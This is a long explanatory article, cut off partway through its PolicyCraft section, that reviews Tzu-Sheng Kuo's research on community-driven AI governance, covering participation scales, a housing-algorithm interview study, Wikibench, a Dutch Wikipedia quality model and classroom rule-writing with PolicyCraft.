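# Tzu-Sheng Kuo's research on community-driven AI policy and governance

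## Kuo's career and the argument for community-driven AI

Tzu-Sheng Kuo (郭子生) is a doctoral researcher at Carnegie Mellon University in Pittsburgh who works in human-computer interaction (HCI), the study of how people use computers and how to design computers that suit them. Kuo builds software and group procedures that let the people affected by an AI system help design, evaluate and govern it. On a personal web page, Kuo describes the goal as a move away from a "top-down and centralized approach to AI development" toward community-driven, deliberative and democratic processes. In this work, a community is a group with shared norms that uses an AI system or is affected by it, such as Wikipedia's editors, a university class or the members of a Discord chat server. A process is community-driven when the members make the decisions themselves, rather than being consulted by others who then decide.

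According to Kuo's *Curriculum Vitae*, Kuo studied electrical engineering at National Taiwan University (bachelor's, 2014 to 2019) and Stanford (master's, 2019 to 2021), then began a doctorate at Carnegie Mellon in 2021 under Kenneth Holstein and Haiyi Zhu. Some of the early papers dealt with pop-up props for virtual reality and an autocomplete tool for people prototyping circuits. Kuo began working with communities at Carnegie Mellon and added governance later. A *Short Bio* from 2024 mentions community-driven AI design and evaluation, and Kuo's later web page lists governance as well.

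In late 2025 that page described Kuo as a fifth-year student. Zhu (2026), in *Curriculum Vitae*, still listed Kuo as a doctoral student in June 2026, and the page *Ken Holstein* at EPFL, the Swiss university where Holstein now teaches, did the same in September.

Kuo is first author of four papers on communities and AI. The first (2023), with Hong Shen as equal first author, reports interviews about AI in homeless services. The second presents Wikibench (2024), a system for Wikipedia. PolicyCraft (2025) lets a group write rules for its own members, and Botender (2026) lets a group design its own chatbots. Holstein and Zhu are joint senior authors of all four papers, so Kuo shares the positions in them with co-authors. Kuo also co-authored PolicyPad, which concerns policies for language models.

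### Rules for people and rules for models

This research involves two easily confused kinds of written rule. One is the community policy, which is a rule for people. *PolicyCraft* (Kuo, Chen and colleagues, 2025) defines policies as principles, guidelines and written rules that guide behaviour in communities and organisations. It focuses on regulatory policies, which set out what members may and may not do, rather than policies that allocate resources or responsibilities. Examples of regulatory policies include a Reddit forum's moderation rules, a town's zoning regulations and a course's rules on generative AI.

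A large language model (LLM) is an AI system, trained on text, that answers in text. An LLM policy is a written set of rules and aims for how such a model should behave. Some of these policies are long documents that a company uses in training. Others are prompts, the plain-language instructions that people give to a model. Kuo, Liu and colleagues (2026) note in *Botender* that people who build agents on language models commonly write the principles that govern the agent as prompts.

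Suppose a class decides that students may ask a chatbot to check their grammar but not to draft an essay. This community policy applies to the students whatever software they use. They have to read it, interpret it and choose to follow it, and an instructor has to deal with those who don't. Now suppose the class runs its own chatbot and tells it in the prompt to decline to draft essays. This instruction applies to anyone who uses that chatbot and doesn't rely on them to follow a rule, but a student can still use a different chatbot. The prompt's wording may also fail to produce the intended output, even if the class agrees completely about what students should do.

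People write both kinds of policy in general terms, before they know all the situations that will come up, so Kuo and the co-authors rely heavily on cases. These are concrete scenarios that a group can judge one at a time, even before its members agree on a rule.

### How the argument runs

The introductions to PolicyCraft and Botender each give part of the argument for putting communities in charge. Kuo and colleagues describe policy development as typically top-down and centralised, with little or no input from the people it affects. On social platforms, for example, a central trust and safety team enforces content rules that users had no part in writing. With AI tools, the problem starts earlier, at the design stage. Online communities often adopt third-party bots, which allow little customisation, or depend on the few members who can program.

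Kuo also claims that people outside a community often don't know enough about it to build what it needs. In the Botender paper, Kuo and colleagues cite a study of more than two thousand requests on a Reddit forum where communities ask volunteer developers for bots. Developers often struggled to understand what the communities wanted. They also tend to leave when the bot is finished, so they never see its effects and cannot adjust it.

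Being an insider is not enough either. Technically skilled Wikipedia patrollers built bots to undo suspected vandalism, but the bots discouraged new contributors, whom other Wikipedians were trying to keep. The patrollers knew Wikipedia very well but, on this account, lacked input from the rest of the community, so the example is more about broad participation than local knowledge.

The argument then divides into two claims. The first is that rules and tools made without the community will fit it badly. The second is that members will regard them as illegitimate, and may then ignore the rules, go on strike or leave. The PolicyCraft paper's example is Stack Overflow, a question-and-answer site for programmers, where volunteer moderators organised a strike against a new policy on moderating AI-generated content, which the platform had begun to enforce without first communicating with the community.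 The strike is good evidence that imposing a rule can harm a platform that runs on volunteers. It is weaker evidence that imposed rules fit badly, because a strike of this kind reflects anger at both the content of a rule and the way it was introduced.

The remedy comes from the political economist Elinor Ostrom, who studied how groups manage shared resources. One of her principles is that people affected by a set of working rules should be able to "participate in modifying those rules". Kuo and colleagues give two reasons to follow it, one for each branch. Participants bring local knowledge, so the rules suit local circumstances, and people may accept a rule they voted against if the discussion that produced it was open and inclusive. Much of Ostrom's evidence came from groups with fairly clear boundaries, such as the users of a fishery or irrigation system. A university class also has fairly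 clear boundaries, unlike the users of a general-purpose chatbot.

A few hundred people will struggle to write a rule together. Members of one community disagree, and because policies are abstract, it is often hard to tell whether they disagree about the wording or about what should happen in practice. Volunteers also have different amounts of time, and without some coordination even willing ones get little done. Because of these difficulties, Kuo's papers present software as well as a principle. Language models now let anyone change a bot's behaviour by editing ordinary prose. Kuo and colleagues see this as an opening for members who cannot code, but they also note that non-experts tend to write prompts with a single situation in mind and overlook what happens in others.

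Both branches of the argument rest on consequences, so neither would give a reason to object if an expert team wrote rules that fitted perfectly and that everyone accepted. Political theory offers another reason, which is that people have an equal claim to a say in the rules they live under. In *Democratic AI is Possible*, Ovadya, Redman and colleagues (2024) use this reason alongside the other two. Summarising the literature, they write that democracy can legitimise power, distribute it in line with people's moral equality and draw on what many people know.

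### Participation without power

In *Participation in the Age of Foundation Models*, Suresh, Tseng and colleagues (2024) use the term "participation-washing" to describe institutions that invite people to participate but concede nothing. They look for it using a framework by Delgado and co-authors, which has four modes of participation. In consultation, developers elicit people's preferences. In inclusion, people deliberate about particular design choices. In collaboration, they create the options together with the developers. In ownership, they shape the whole design process. The same exercise can fall under different modes for its goal, participants, form and stakes.

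Most of what AI companies do is at the low end of participation. In reinforcement learning from human feedback, a standard way of tuning a model, crowd-workers or contractors compare two outputs, which Suresh and colleagues rate as consultation in every respect. Anthropic's Collective Constitutional AI of 2023 went further. A representative sample of about 1,000 US adults voted on principles for a model or proposed their own, and Anthropic trained a research model on the results. But it kept the principles that drew high agreement and dropped the contested ones, such as those on whether individual or collective good should come first. Participants had no say in whether Anthropic should build the model, what other data should go into it or what people could use it for.

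Ovadya and colleagues respond with a scale for stating exactly how much power has been transferred. It has six levels and is inspired by the levels of autonomy for self-driving cars. Quan Ze Chen and Amy X. Zhang, who co-wrote both PolicyCraft and Botender, are among the authors, but Kuo is not. Below, "company" means any body that could otherwise decide alone, and the running example is a set of rules on how AI systems may persuade people.

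| Level | Role of the democratic process | What happens to the rules on persuasion |
|---|---|---|
| L0 | None | The company writes them |
| L1 | Informs | Participants make recommendations, which the company interprets as it likes |
| L2 | Specifies | Participants write usable rules, which take effect unless the company amends or vetoes them by a procedure fixed in advance |
| L3 | Binds | The rules take effect if they are feasible, and the company has no veto |
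| L4 | Initiates | A binding process starts automatically whenever a condition set in advance arises |
| L5 | Governs itself | Democratic bodies, with checks and balances, also decide when and how such processes run |

On this scale, Collective Constitutional AI arguably reaches L1, though one clause from it was used in training a deployed model. Meta's Oversight Board, which reviews the company's content decisions, operates at L4 when it rules on individual posts and at L1 when it advises on policy.

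A scale makes inflated claims easier to expose, but it doesn't give a company a reason to move up it. Ovadya and colleagues argue that sharing decisions costs a company less than reacting to regulation or losing public trust, and that it can break internal deadlock over controversial choices. Suresh and colleagues, by contrast, describe firms that exist to protect shareholders, stress that they are not liable for what others do with their products, and worry about the criticism an outside partner might bring. This account seems closer to the record both papers describe, in which companies' consultations on AI rarely get beyond L1.

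The same test applies to Kuo's own systems. Kuo and colleagues say that PolicyCraft moves participants from a consultative role to a more collaborative one, because they draft the policy and do not only supply opinions for someone else to summarise. In their classroom study, instructors and students refined the students' rules before the courses adopted them. This gave students much more influence than a survey would have, though instructors still helped shape the final text.

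### Who takes part

The more power participants have, the more it matters who they are, but power and representativeness do not always go together. The Oversight Board's rulings on posts bind Meta, though Meta did not design the board to be democratically representative, while Meta's Community Forums on AI are meant to be representative but only inform the company. Ovadya and colleagues lean toward sortition, the selection of participants by lot from the affected population. They would ask whether a process is representative both when people propose options and when they decide, and what barriers skew it. They also warn against giving participants more power too early, since an institution could bind itself to a bad decision by an uninformed or unrepresentative group.

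Kuo's papers instead try to make taking part easier. PolicyCraft lets members draft policies or just vote on them, and Botender works inside the platform where the community already talks. This should bring in more people, but the group will still be self-selected, and the members with the most time will probably write most of the rules. An instructor could use the class roll to draw a sample of students or ask everyone to join, but no such list exists for Wikipedia's readers.

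### Local participation and general-purpose models

The most far-reaching objection concerns foundation models, the large models that companies train on broad data so that developers can adapt them to almost any task. Suresh and colleagues argue that such models have a "participatory ceiling", a limit on how far affected communities can shape them. Corporate control is part of the reason, but the limit would remain even if a university or a government owned the model, because participation works when people reason about a setting they know, and a foundation model has no particular setting. In their example, a high-school teacher can use what they know from teaching to discuss the risks of a tutoring tool in their own classroom, but not to judge whether "being respectful" matters more for a language model than "conveying clear intentions".

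They propose to move most participation elsewhere, to two layers named by extending the building metaphor in "foundation". The subfloor, just above the foundation, holds the shared data, standards and oversight for one domain, such as health care or journalism, under bodies like non-profits, local governments or unions. Above it are the surfaces, which are the particular applications. One example is software that transcribes conversations between doctors and patients. At the subfloor, patient organisations could pool recordings of different dialects and accents, use them to adapt a shared speech model, and list the risks that audits should cover. At the surface, one clinic's patients and staff would then decide whether they want the tool at all, without the clinic having to repeat the audit alone. The example is hypothetical but draws on current uses and on discussions with an expert in the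 field.

Seen this way, Kuo's systems mostly leave the underlying model alone. A class writes rules for its own coursework, and members of a Discord server edit their bot's prompt. This avoids the ceiling, but it gives the community no control over the model's training data or the company's decision to change or withdraw the model. If the harm lies in the model itself, a better prompt may not fix it.

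Ovadya and colleagues are more hopeful about public participation in decisions at the top. They think the case for handing over a decision is strongest when it harms or benefits third parties who cannot easily opt out, and when the effects are large enough to justify the expense of a democratic process. One of their examples is setting safety thresholds for releasing a more capable model. The two papers disagree less than the word "ceiling" suggests, because Suresh and colleagues also want deeper participation at the foundation and say only that it is not enough by itself. They differ on whether ordinary people can judge general questions about AI well when given time and information, which studies of single communities, including Kuo's, cannot settle.

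Ovadya and colleagues also respond to some broader criticisms. They agree that individuals should choose how to use AI in most cases, but argue that this fails where the effects fall on others or where switching between systems is hard. They see government regulation as necessary but slow, often limited by national borders, and open to use by leaders who want to entrench their power. They grant that maximising profit may benefit society if companies bear the costs they impose on others, which usually requires government action. In response to the worry that democratic processes would slow AI down, they concede that such processes can be very slow and hope for better ones. This worry has much less force at the scale on which Kuo works, such as a five-day trial on a Discord server, than it would for a national assembly on AI.

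### Workshops on governance and on data

Some people who disagree on these questions work together. Kuo was one of nine organisers of a one-day workshop on sociotechnical AI governance (STAIG), held in Yokohama on 27 April 2025 at CHI, the leading HCI conference. K. J. Kevin Feng and Rock Yuren Pang of the University of Washington led the proposal, and the other organisers included Suresh, Tseng and Zhang. The organisers billed it as the first CHI workshop on the subject.

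"Sociotechnical" means treating an AI system together with the people, institutions and practices around it. Feng, Pang and colleagues, in *Sociotechnical AI Governance*, set this against technical AI governance, which deals with components such as data, models and computing power. They consider the technical work valuable and insufficient, because the effects of an AI system also depend on who has a stake in it, how organisations work, who holds power and what the local norms are. They put four challenges to participants, adapted from earlier work by Dean and co-authors:

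- anticipating which risks governance should address first
- identifying where to concentrate effort, and who should take part and lead
- designing measures and tools that people can use in practice
- evaluating whether those measures work, in the short and the long term

Kuo's systems belong mainly under the third heading, while the objections about power and representation fall under the second.

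The organisers expected about 30 people in person and 15 online. They planned a public repository of goals, research questions and resources, and possibly a report. Individual papers also came out of the day. In *The Sociotechnical Turn in AI Governance*, for example, Mehrotra, De Winkel and colleagues (2025) looked for points of agreement and disagreement within sociotechnical research on AI. The need for such work suggests that the meaning of "sociotechnical" was still unsettled.

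Some of Kuo's older work concerns the data used in machine learning. Machine-learning researchers have usually held a dataset fixed and competed to build the best model for it. Data-centric research instead studies how to choose, label and repair the data. Kuo was one of thirteen organisers of a workshop on DataPerf, a set of benchmarks for data-centric research, at the machine-learning conference ICML in 2022. The DataPerf paper appeared at the NeurIPS conference in 2023, with Mark Mazumder as first author and Kuo as one of 44 authors.

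At ICML 2023, Kuo was among sixteen organisers of a broader workshop on data-centric machine learning research (DMLR). Later that year, Luis Oala and 37 co-authors, including Kuo, released *DMLR: Data-centric Machine Learning Research – Past, Present and Future*. With so many contributors to each, neither should be read as a statement of Kuo's own views, but their focus on data connects them to Kuo's later work. Developers score an AI system's output against an evaluation dataset, a set of labelled examples, so whoever writes the labels decides what counts as a correct answer. In 2024, Wikibench let Wikipedia's editors write the labels.

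## Interviews about a housing algorithm and a field study on Wikipedia

Before Wikibench, Kuo studied a higher-stakes AI system with people who had almost no say in it. Kuo, Jones and colleagues (2023), in *Understanding Frontline Workers' and Unhoused Individuals' Perspectives on AI*, asked homeless people and frontline workers about an algorithm that ranks applicants for housing in a US county. Kuo and Hong Shen led the study, which won a Best Paper Award at CHI, according to Kuo's web page. The paper uses a pseudonym for the system, the Housing Allocation Algorithm (HAA), but the county reports it cites come from Allegheny County, which includes Pittsburgh.

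### How the county ranks applicants

The county has enough available housing for fewer than half of its homeless people. It used to rank applicants with a long questionnaire, which asked, for example, whether they had exchanged sex for money or run drugs for someone. Officials doubted that the answers were accurate and worried that such questions made people relive trauma. They worked with outside researchers to build a system that uses government records instead.

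A county worker checks that an applicant is eligible and presses a button. HAA then pulls the person's records from the county's data warehouse and estimates how likely three events are over the next 12 months if the person stays homeless:

- more than four visits to an emergency room
- at least one mental health hospital stay paid for by Medicaid, the public health insurance for people on low incomes
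- at least one jail booking

HAA uses these estimates to produce a score from 1 to 10, and the worker puts the applicant on the waiting lists for that score. The county wants to know whom homelessness will harm most, but no database records this, so as proxies it predicts the three events, which are in its databases.

Workers can use a version of the old questionnaire if they think the score is wrong or if the county has less than 90 days of data on someone. In rare cases, they file a special request for priority.

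### Explaining the algorithm with comics

The county had published the reasoning behind HAA in long technical reports. Kuo and the co-authors turned it into eight comic strips, one for each stage of development, from the choice of problem and data to testing, deployment and feedback. Each strip opens with a few panels that present a design choice, followed by an empty panel and an open question. One strip covers the events that HAA uses to predict harm.

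Once a participant had answered, the researcher shared some anonymous answers from earlier participants and then revealed the last panel, which showed what the county had chosen. This let people form their own ideas before they saw the official one. The strips used a gender-neutral character so participants could talk about homelessness without talking about themselves. The researchers met people one at a time because unhoused people might not speak freely in front of the workers who assess them. The strip on whether the county was solving the right problem came last, when participants knew how the system worked.

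Twenty-one people took part: four county workers who ran HAA daily, five people from non-profit services, and twelve who were or had been homeless. Sessions lasted 108 minutes on average, and each participant received $60.

### What participants objected to

Some participants opposed ranking people at all. They saw housing as a right, and wanted the county to provide more of it or to help people as soon as they became homeless. One asked what more it would take to show that they were "important enough to live somewhere".

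Others accepted that somebody has to choose who gets housing while it is scarce, but objected to what HAA counts. Emergency rooms, psychiatric wards and jails all cost public money, and a non-profit worker suspected that the system measured "financial cost to systems that have power" more than harm to people. The proxies can also be misleading. A county worker described someone who goes to the emergency room every week, then stops and moves into a tent. The records now show fewer visits, although the person's health has probably got worse.

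Many objections concerned people whom the records miss. Some avoid hospitals because of how staff have treated them. One participant had walked out while in pain after staff searched them for the third time. Young adults and people who have just become homeless may have hardly any records. A non-profit worker argued that a 25-year-old woman newly alone on the street would score near the bottom, despite being in more danger than someone who had lived there for years.

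Participants disagreed about HAA's exclusion of race. One non-profit worker thought that a system could not be equitable if it ignored discrimination against Black people, but several unhoused participants, including one who identified as African American, preferred a process that didn't consider race.

The county workers didn't know how HAA weighed the records either. One said the developers had told a supervisor not to ask "what's in the sausage". Workers could use the questionnaire instead when a score looked wrong, but the county discouraged this. One worker had to argue for special priority for a man with schizophrenia who had spent two years in abandoned houses and scored only three.

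Participants proposed a range of changes:

- regular feedback sessions about HAA, like the yearly conversations that service providers remembered having about the old questionnaire
- written accounts of a person's circumstances, to go with the numbers
- training for frontline workers, and the authority to overrule a score
- a separate route for people who are fairly stable and need only a little help
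- judging the system by whether people keep their housing and find satisfying work
- using the county's data to connect people with other services, and to spare them from repeating their history at every office

Participants identified particular weaknesses in HAA's proxies and data, and often gave examples that a developer could investigate. This is good evidence that people without technical training can say a lot about HAA, which many people in the county doubted, according to the workers. The worker who gave the example of the tent shared this doubt, and expected community members to have views on the housing programmes but not on the algorithm.

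The interviews can't show how common any of these views are. The sample was small, and the researchers found unhoused participants through county workers and service providers, so they probably missed many of the same people who are missing from HAA's records. They also did not compare scores with what later happened to applicants. The workers' stories are good evidence that HAA misjudges some people, but not that it does so more often than the questionnaire or a worker's own judgment. The researchers did not compare the comics with ordinary interviews either, so it is hard to know how much the comics helped.

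Some service providers contacted the county afterwards, hoping to improve the system, and one participant planned to send the county updated medical documents. The paper reports no change to HAA, and Kuo and colleagues leave to future work the question of how to build such feedback into a system.

In *AI Failure Cards*, a follow-up with Kuo as third author, Tang, Zhi and colleagues (2024) showed 22 people comic stories about seven ways HAA fails and asked what could be done about them. They also recorded what people already do to limit the harm. For example, workers rephrase questions so that applicants recognise abuse they had at first denied, and bring up doubtful scores at regular case conferences. According to Carnegie Mellon University's *CommunityAI*, the wider project has since grown into a set of open-access methods that other organisations can adapt.

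### How Wikibench works

Participants in the housing study could criticise an AI system but had no way to test it. In *Wikibench*, Kuo, Kim and colleagues (2024) built a tool for testing AI systems on Wikipedia.

Volunteers called patrollers check recent changes to Wikipedia and undo the harmful ones. Many rely on ORES, a service with AI models, including one that flags edits likely to be damaging. Kuo and colleagues cite an estimate that reviewing every edit in all of Wikipedia's languages would take 483 hours of work a day without such a model, and about a tenth of that with it. The labels used to train and evaluate ORES came from a separate website, Wikilabels, where a single volunteer judged each edit.

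Kuo and the co-authors first interviewed eight Wikipedians, who wanted labelling to be public, open to discussion and part of the work they already did. One compared capturing editors' judgments as they worked to "sticking a waterwheel in a river". The process in Wikibench runs as follows:

1. A patroller who is checking an edit in the usual way can add it to the dataset, using a panel that Wikibench places on the same page.
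2. The patroller labels the edit as damaging or not, and as made in good or bad faith. These are separate labels because a well-meaning newcomer can damage an article without being a vandal. The patroller can also mark low confidence and leave a note.
3. The first person's answers become the edit's "primary label", which is meant to represent the community's shared view. If a later editor disagrees with it, Wikibench suggests a discussion.
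4. Each edit has its own page, which shows the primary label alongside everyone's individual labels and notes. A linked talk page is there for longer arguments.
5. Any participant can change the primary label, and Wikibench then notifies the people who labelled the edit before. Only the person who gave an individual label can change it.

Wikibench doesn't set the primary label by majority vote, following Wikipedia's principle that "polling is not a substitute for discussion". Participants liked this, and PolicyCraft later borrowed Wikibench's open editing. Another page lists the whole dataset, which editors can sort to find edits with few labels or a lot of disagreement.

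### A dispute about links

One of the edits added links to an article that already had too many. Two participants disagreed about whether to label it damaging, which led four more to join the discussion from the page that lists the dataset. One of the four wrote that overlinking damages legibility, especially in a section that was already 80% links. Another agreed that the article had too many links but thought that this was "not really damaging the article".

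A participant opened a discussion on the edit's talk page, and five people replied. They soon realised that they were arguing about the meaning of "damaging" as much as about the links, so one of them moved the question to the whole project's talk page, where participants rewrote the researchers' definition. The researchers had written only that the label indicates whether an edit damages the article. Under the new definition, participants compare the article before and after the edit, ignore anything else the editor could have improved, and default to "not damaging" if the article is neither better nor worse.

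The paper doesn't report the edit's final label, and the new definition doesn't determine it, because an editor who finds the extra links hard to read can still say that the article got worse. But the participants now had a common test, and they had found the gap in the definition themselves.

Other disputes were easier to resolve. One participant saw nothing wrong with an edit that added a picture of a coffee from Southeast Asia, until a participant in Singapore explained in a note that a company logo made the image a copyright violation.

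### What a week of labelling produced

Twelve editors of English Wikipedia used Wikibench for a week in 2023. The researchers asked each editor for at least ten labels and three discussions a day on five days, and offered each $150, which some declined. All twelve gave more than the minimum number of labels, and half gave over three times the minimum. They built a dataset of 757 edits, and their primary labels marked 61% of these as damaging and 48% as made in bad faith.

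To separate disagreement from uncertainty, Kuo and colleagues calculated two measures for each edit. The first was the standard deviation of its labels, with "damaging" coded as −1 and "not damaging" as 1, which is zero when everyone agrees and highest when opinion splits evenly. The second was the share of labels that editors had marked as low confidence. Most edits with several labels had little disagreement and high confidence. When people disagreed and were unsure, the edit was probably ambiguous. Confident disagreement more likely reflected different views, as with an edit that split up a link, which broke Wikipedia's style guide but arguably made the text easier to read. On a few edits, people agreed without being sure. These differences would not be visible in a dataset with only one label per edit.

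Many of the primary labels reflect one editor's opinion rather than the consensus they were meant to represent. Only 57% of the edits received labels from two or more people, partly because participants dropped out after their final interviews. One participant also worried that newer editors would follow the "big guys", since everyone could see who had given each label.

A small second study compared Wikibench's primary labels with those from the older system, Wikilabels. The participants had relabelled 90 edits from Wikilabels, and the two sets of labels differed on 33 of them. Five other Wikipedians then judged those 33 edits using ordinary Wikipedia pages, without seeing the earlier labels. Their shared verdicts tended to match Wikibench's labels. This supports the view that discussion brings labels closer to what editors would jointly decide, though all five had signed up for or shown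 interest in the main study and may not be typical.

### Scoring Wikipedia's own AI tools

The dataset made it possible to compare ORES with Revert-Risk, a newer model that the Wikimedia Foundation, the non-profit behind Wikipedia, developed to replace it. ORES was trained on labels from volunteers, while Revert-Risk was trained on Wikipedia's history to predict whether other editors would undo an edit. According to the Foundation's documentation, Revert-Risk predicted reverts better than ORES in almost all scenarios.

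The order changed on the Wikibench data, where ORES had an AUC of 0.84 and Revert-Risk 0.79. AUC is the probability that a model rates a randomly chosen damaging edit as riskier than a randomly chosen harmless one, so guessing would score 0.5. Revert-Risk was more likely to flag harmless edits, and one example suggests why. A vandal kept undoing an edit that removed vandalism. Revert-Risk correctly predicted that someone would revert this edit, but wrongly rated it as damaging.

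This is a strong argument for asking what a test dataset measures before trusting the result. It is weaker evidence that ORES is the better tool for Wikipedia as a whole, because the gap is modest and twelve patrollers chose most of the edits to label. Some of the 90 edits from Wikilabels may also have been in ORES's training data. The participants saw part of the problem and added a warning to the dataset that it was not a representative sample and that nobody should use it elsewhere on Wikipedia without first getting a strong consensus.

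The study shows that volunteers can build a test of this kind during their normal work and change its rules as they go. It doesn't show that either AI tool improved as a result. Wikibench seems to have remained a research project, with no published sign that editors kept using it. Its pages were in an author's sandbox, a Wikipedia area for experiments. The code is public, but Kuo's list of publications in late 2025 included no later Wikibench study.

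### A quality scale for Dutch Wikipedia

In another project, editors shaped the model as well as the test. *Collective Meaning Cascades but Strange Ducks Swim Upstream* (Halfaker, Kuo and colleagues, 2025) describes how Dutch Wikipedians and developers built an AI model that grades articles. Aaron Halfaker, who also worked on Wikibench, led the paper. The project began in 2019, well before Wikibench, as an attempt to build something useful, and only later became a case study.

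English Wikipedia already had a quality scale and a model to apply it, but Dutch editors didn't want to adopt the English scale. They had names for the worst articles (*beginnetje*, a small beginning) and the best (*etalage*, a shop window), but had discussed the grades in between since 2004 without agreeing on them. Some feared losing control of their content to AI, so the community agreed only to an experiment that individual editors could opt into.

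The developers started with an A-to-E scale that everyone involved knew was too simple, and used the model's mistakes to prompt discussions. Both the scale and the model went through three versions.

| Version | Rules for the middle grades | What followed |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Grade C means 3,000 to 5,000 bytes of text | Editors reviewed 100 predictions and pointed to poor sources and writing, which length does not capture |
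| 2 | C requires an infobox (a summary panel), and D requires at least one source | Editors labelled 100 more articles, three people to each, and disagreed on 56 |
| 3 | The source rule starts at C, and general sources at the end of an article may count | The new model reached 80.8% accuracy across the five grades |

The disagreements over version 2 came partly from the rule on sources. Some editors applied it very strictly, so good articles with an old style of sourcing may have received low grades. The editors discussed this and relaxed the rule.

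Ciell Brusse, a Dutch Wikipedia administrator and co-author of the paper, also set up a page where anyone could report odd predictions. Its name came from a Dutch expression for things that don't belong, roughly "strange duck in the pond". Brusse discussed the reports with editors each week and summarized them for the developers. If a prediction broke a sensible guideline, the developers had to fix the model. If it followed a bad guideline, both the guideline and the model needed to change. Sometimes the prediction and the guideline were both right, and the discussion cleared up a misunderstanding.

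An accuracy of 80.8% is far above the 20% that random guessing would give on five equally common grades, and the developers reached it with only 160 training articles. But each new model came with changes to the scale or the data, so we can't tell from this figure how much better the third model was than the first. The case also has no comparison group. Halfaker and colleagues credit the progress to arguing about concrete predictions and whether they were useful, rather than about quality in the abstract. That is plausible after so many failed attempts, but Brusse's weekly work may also have contributed, and another community would need someone to do the same.

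## PolicyCraft: a classroom experiment in writing rules for AI use

The Dutch editors made progress once they had particular articles to argue about. PolicyCraft, which Kuo and co-authors presented at CHI in 2025, applies a similar idea to rules for people. Members of a community write the rules on a website and test them against concrete cases. In the main study, students in two university courses wrote rules for using generative AI in their coursework.

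### Why cases help

One rule from the study was titled "AI as a Tool, Not a Substitute". Two students who would both allow outlines from a chatbot could still disagree about this rule if only one of them thinks that asking for an outline makes the chatbot a "substitute". Better wording would solve this. But if one of them wants to ban outlines, better wording will only make the disagreement clearer. Asking both whether a student may get an outline from a chatbot shows whether they disagree about the wording or about what to allow.

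People already think of cases when they make rules, but Kuo and colleagues argue that they do so haphazardly. For example, someone may ask for different wording without mentioning the situation that prompted the request. In PolicyCraft, members post each case separately, then vote on and discuss it regardless of what the rules currently allow. Kuo and colleagues call this "case-grounded deliberation".

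Many earlier tools collected opinions and left the drafting to others. Taiwan's government, for example, used a platform called Polis when it drew up rules for Uber. Citizens, taxi drivers and the company submitted short statements and voted on one another's. Other tools let people propose rules and comment on them, but were not built for groups to revise a shared draft.

### Reflective equilibrium

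In the Botender paper, Kuo and colleagues connect this way of working to reflective equilibrium, a method of moral reasoning proposed by the political philosopher John Rawls. A person starts with judgements about what is right and looks for principles that explain them. If a principle conflicts with a judgement, the person can revise either one, and keeps adjusting until the two agree. For example, someone who believes that students must do all their own work may also think it fine for a dyslexic student to use a spelling checker. They can add an exception to the principle, or decide that using the spelling checker is unfair after all. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Reflective Equilibrium*, the standard version also requires people to consider a wide range of rival principles and arguments, so that they do more than make their initial opinions consistent.

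Rawls's early version was for one person thinking alone. Philosophers have since proposed public versions, including one in which the public judges cases but the philosophers work out the principles. PolicyCraft's users do both. Because a group has no single set of judgements, the software uses majority votes instead.

Rawls also wanted people to rely on judgements made when they had nothing to gain or lose. Students have a lot to gain or lose from rules on AI, which is the main reason for involving them. PolicyCraft also differs from Rawls's method when a rule conflicts with the majority's view of a case. It suggests changing the rule, never that the majority reconsider. Members can still persuade one another about a case, but a hasty majority could spoil a good rule.

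### How a group revises a rule

The instructors gave every group in the study the same three starting rules, including "Students may freely use AI for coding assignments with appropriate attribution." They also wrote some cases. In one, a student called Priya pastes code from an AI assistant into her project and credits the assistant, but can't explain what the code does.

Anyone who adds a case like this to a rule gives it a label and a vote. The label records how the current rule would treat the case. Priya gave credit, so the instructors labelled her case "allowed". The vote records whether the person thinks Priya *should* be allowed to do this, and they give a reason for it. A person can therefore label the case "allowed" and vote to disallow it.

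Other members then vote on the case, and see everyone else's votes only after casting their own. Nobody can edit a case, so all the votes refer to the same facts. Members can change the label if they read the rule differently. PolicyCraft compares the label with the majority vote and displays a yellow alert if they don't match:

| Label | Majority vote | What members see |
|---|---|---|
| Allowed | Disallow | An alert suggesting an edit to match the vote |
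| Disallowed | Allow | The same alert |
| Ambiguous | Allow or disallow | An alert suggesting an edit to make the rule clearer |
| Any | Unsure | No alert, because the case needs more discussion |

If most students vote to disallow Priya's case, an alert appears beside it, and any member can rewrite the rule. Before saving the new version, they must review the labels on all the rule's cases, since wording that disallows Priya's case may also disallow one the group wanted to allow. Everyone can see the edit history and undo changes, as on Wikipedia.

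In one of the two classes, the students using PolicyCraft kept the original coding rule but added that students should show they understand any code AI produces, which deals with Priya's case. A comparison group without the case features instead told students to put comments above and below the AI's code, which Priya could easily do.

When the group has finished editing, its members vote anonymously for or against each rule and can add public reasons. A new rule needs at least one case attached before it can go to a vote.

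### The experiment

Two of the paper's co-authors taught the courses, which were electives on how people interact with technology. Each instructor randomly split the class into two groups. One group used PolicyCraft, and the other used a baseline version that let students write, edit and discuss rules but had no case pages, alerts or AI assistants. Students in the baseline group could still bring up cases in discussion.

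The study took three days and involved 68 students. They began with 45 minutes in class, then used the system in three more periods before the second class session. In each period, they had to complete at least seven actions, including creating or editing a rule. The instructors graded them on meeting this quota but not on what they wrote. In that second session, each group voted on its own rules.

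| | Class 1, baseline | Class 1, PolicyCraft | Class 2, baseline | Class 2, PolicyCraft |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Students | 22 | 20 | 14 | 12 |
| Rules proposed | 31 | 19 | 19 | 11 |
| Rules with majority support | 7 (23%) | 14 (74%) | 7 (37%) | 8 (73%) |
| Mean vote entropy | 0.64 | 0.47 | 0.50 | 0.27 |

"Majority support" meant that upvotes had to exceed downvotes by more than half the number of students in the group, which is stricter than the usual test. In a group of 20, a rule with 12 upvotes and 3 downvotes would fail, because its lead would be nine and it would need at least 11.

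Entropy, a measure from information theory, shows how evenly the votes on a rule divide. If p_u is the share of upvotes and p_d the share of downvotes, the entropy H is:

H = −(p_u log₂ p_u + p_d log₂ p_d)

H is 0 when everyone votes the same way and 1 when the vote splits evenly. In Class 1, the PolicyCraft group voted 18 to 1 for a rule on using AI to understand course material. The vote shares are 18/19 and 1/19, so H = 0.947 × 0.078 + 0.053 × 4.248, or about 0.30. The same group voted 13 to 4 against a rule requiring students to hand in their ChatGPT logs. The upvote share is 4/17 and the downvote share is 13/17, so H = 0.235 × 2.087 + 0.765 × 0.387, or about 0.79.

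If all 17 had voted against the logs, the entropy would have been 0, because unanimous rejection also counts as consensus. The lower entropy in the PolicyCraft groups therefore means only that students agreed more about which rules to accept or reject. Students in those groups also gave majority support to a larger share of the rules they had written.

### Responding to other people's cases

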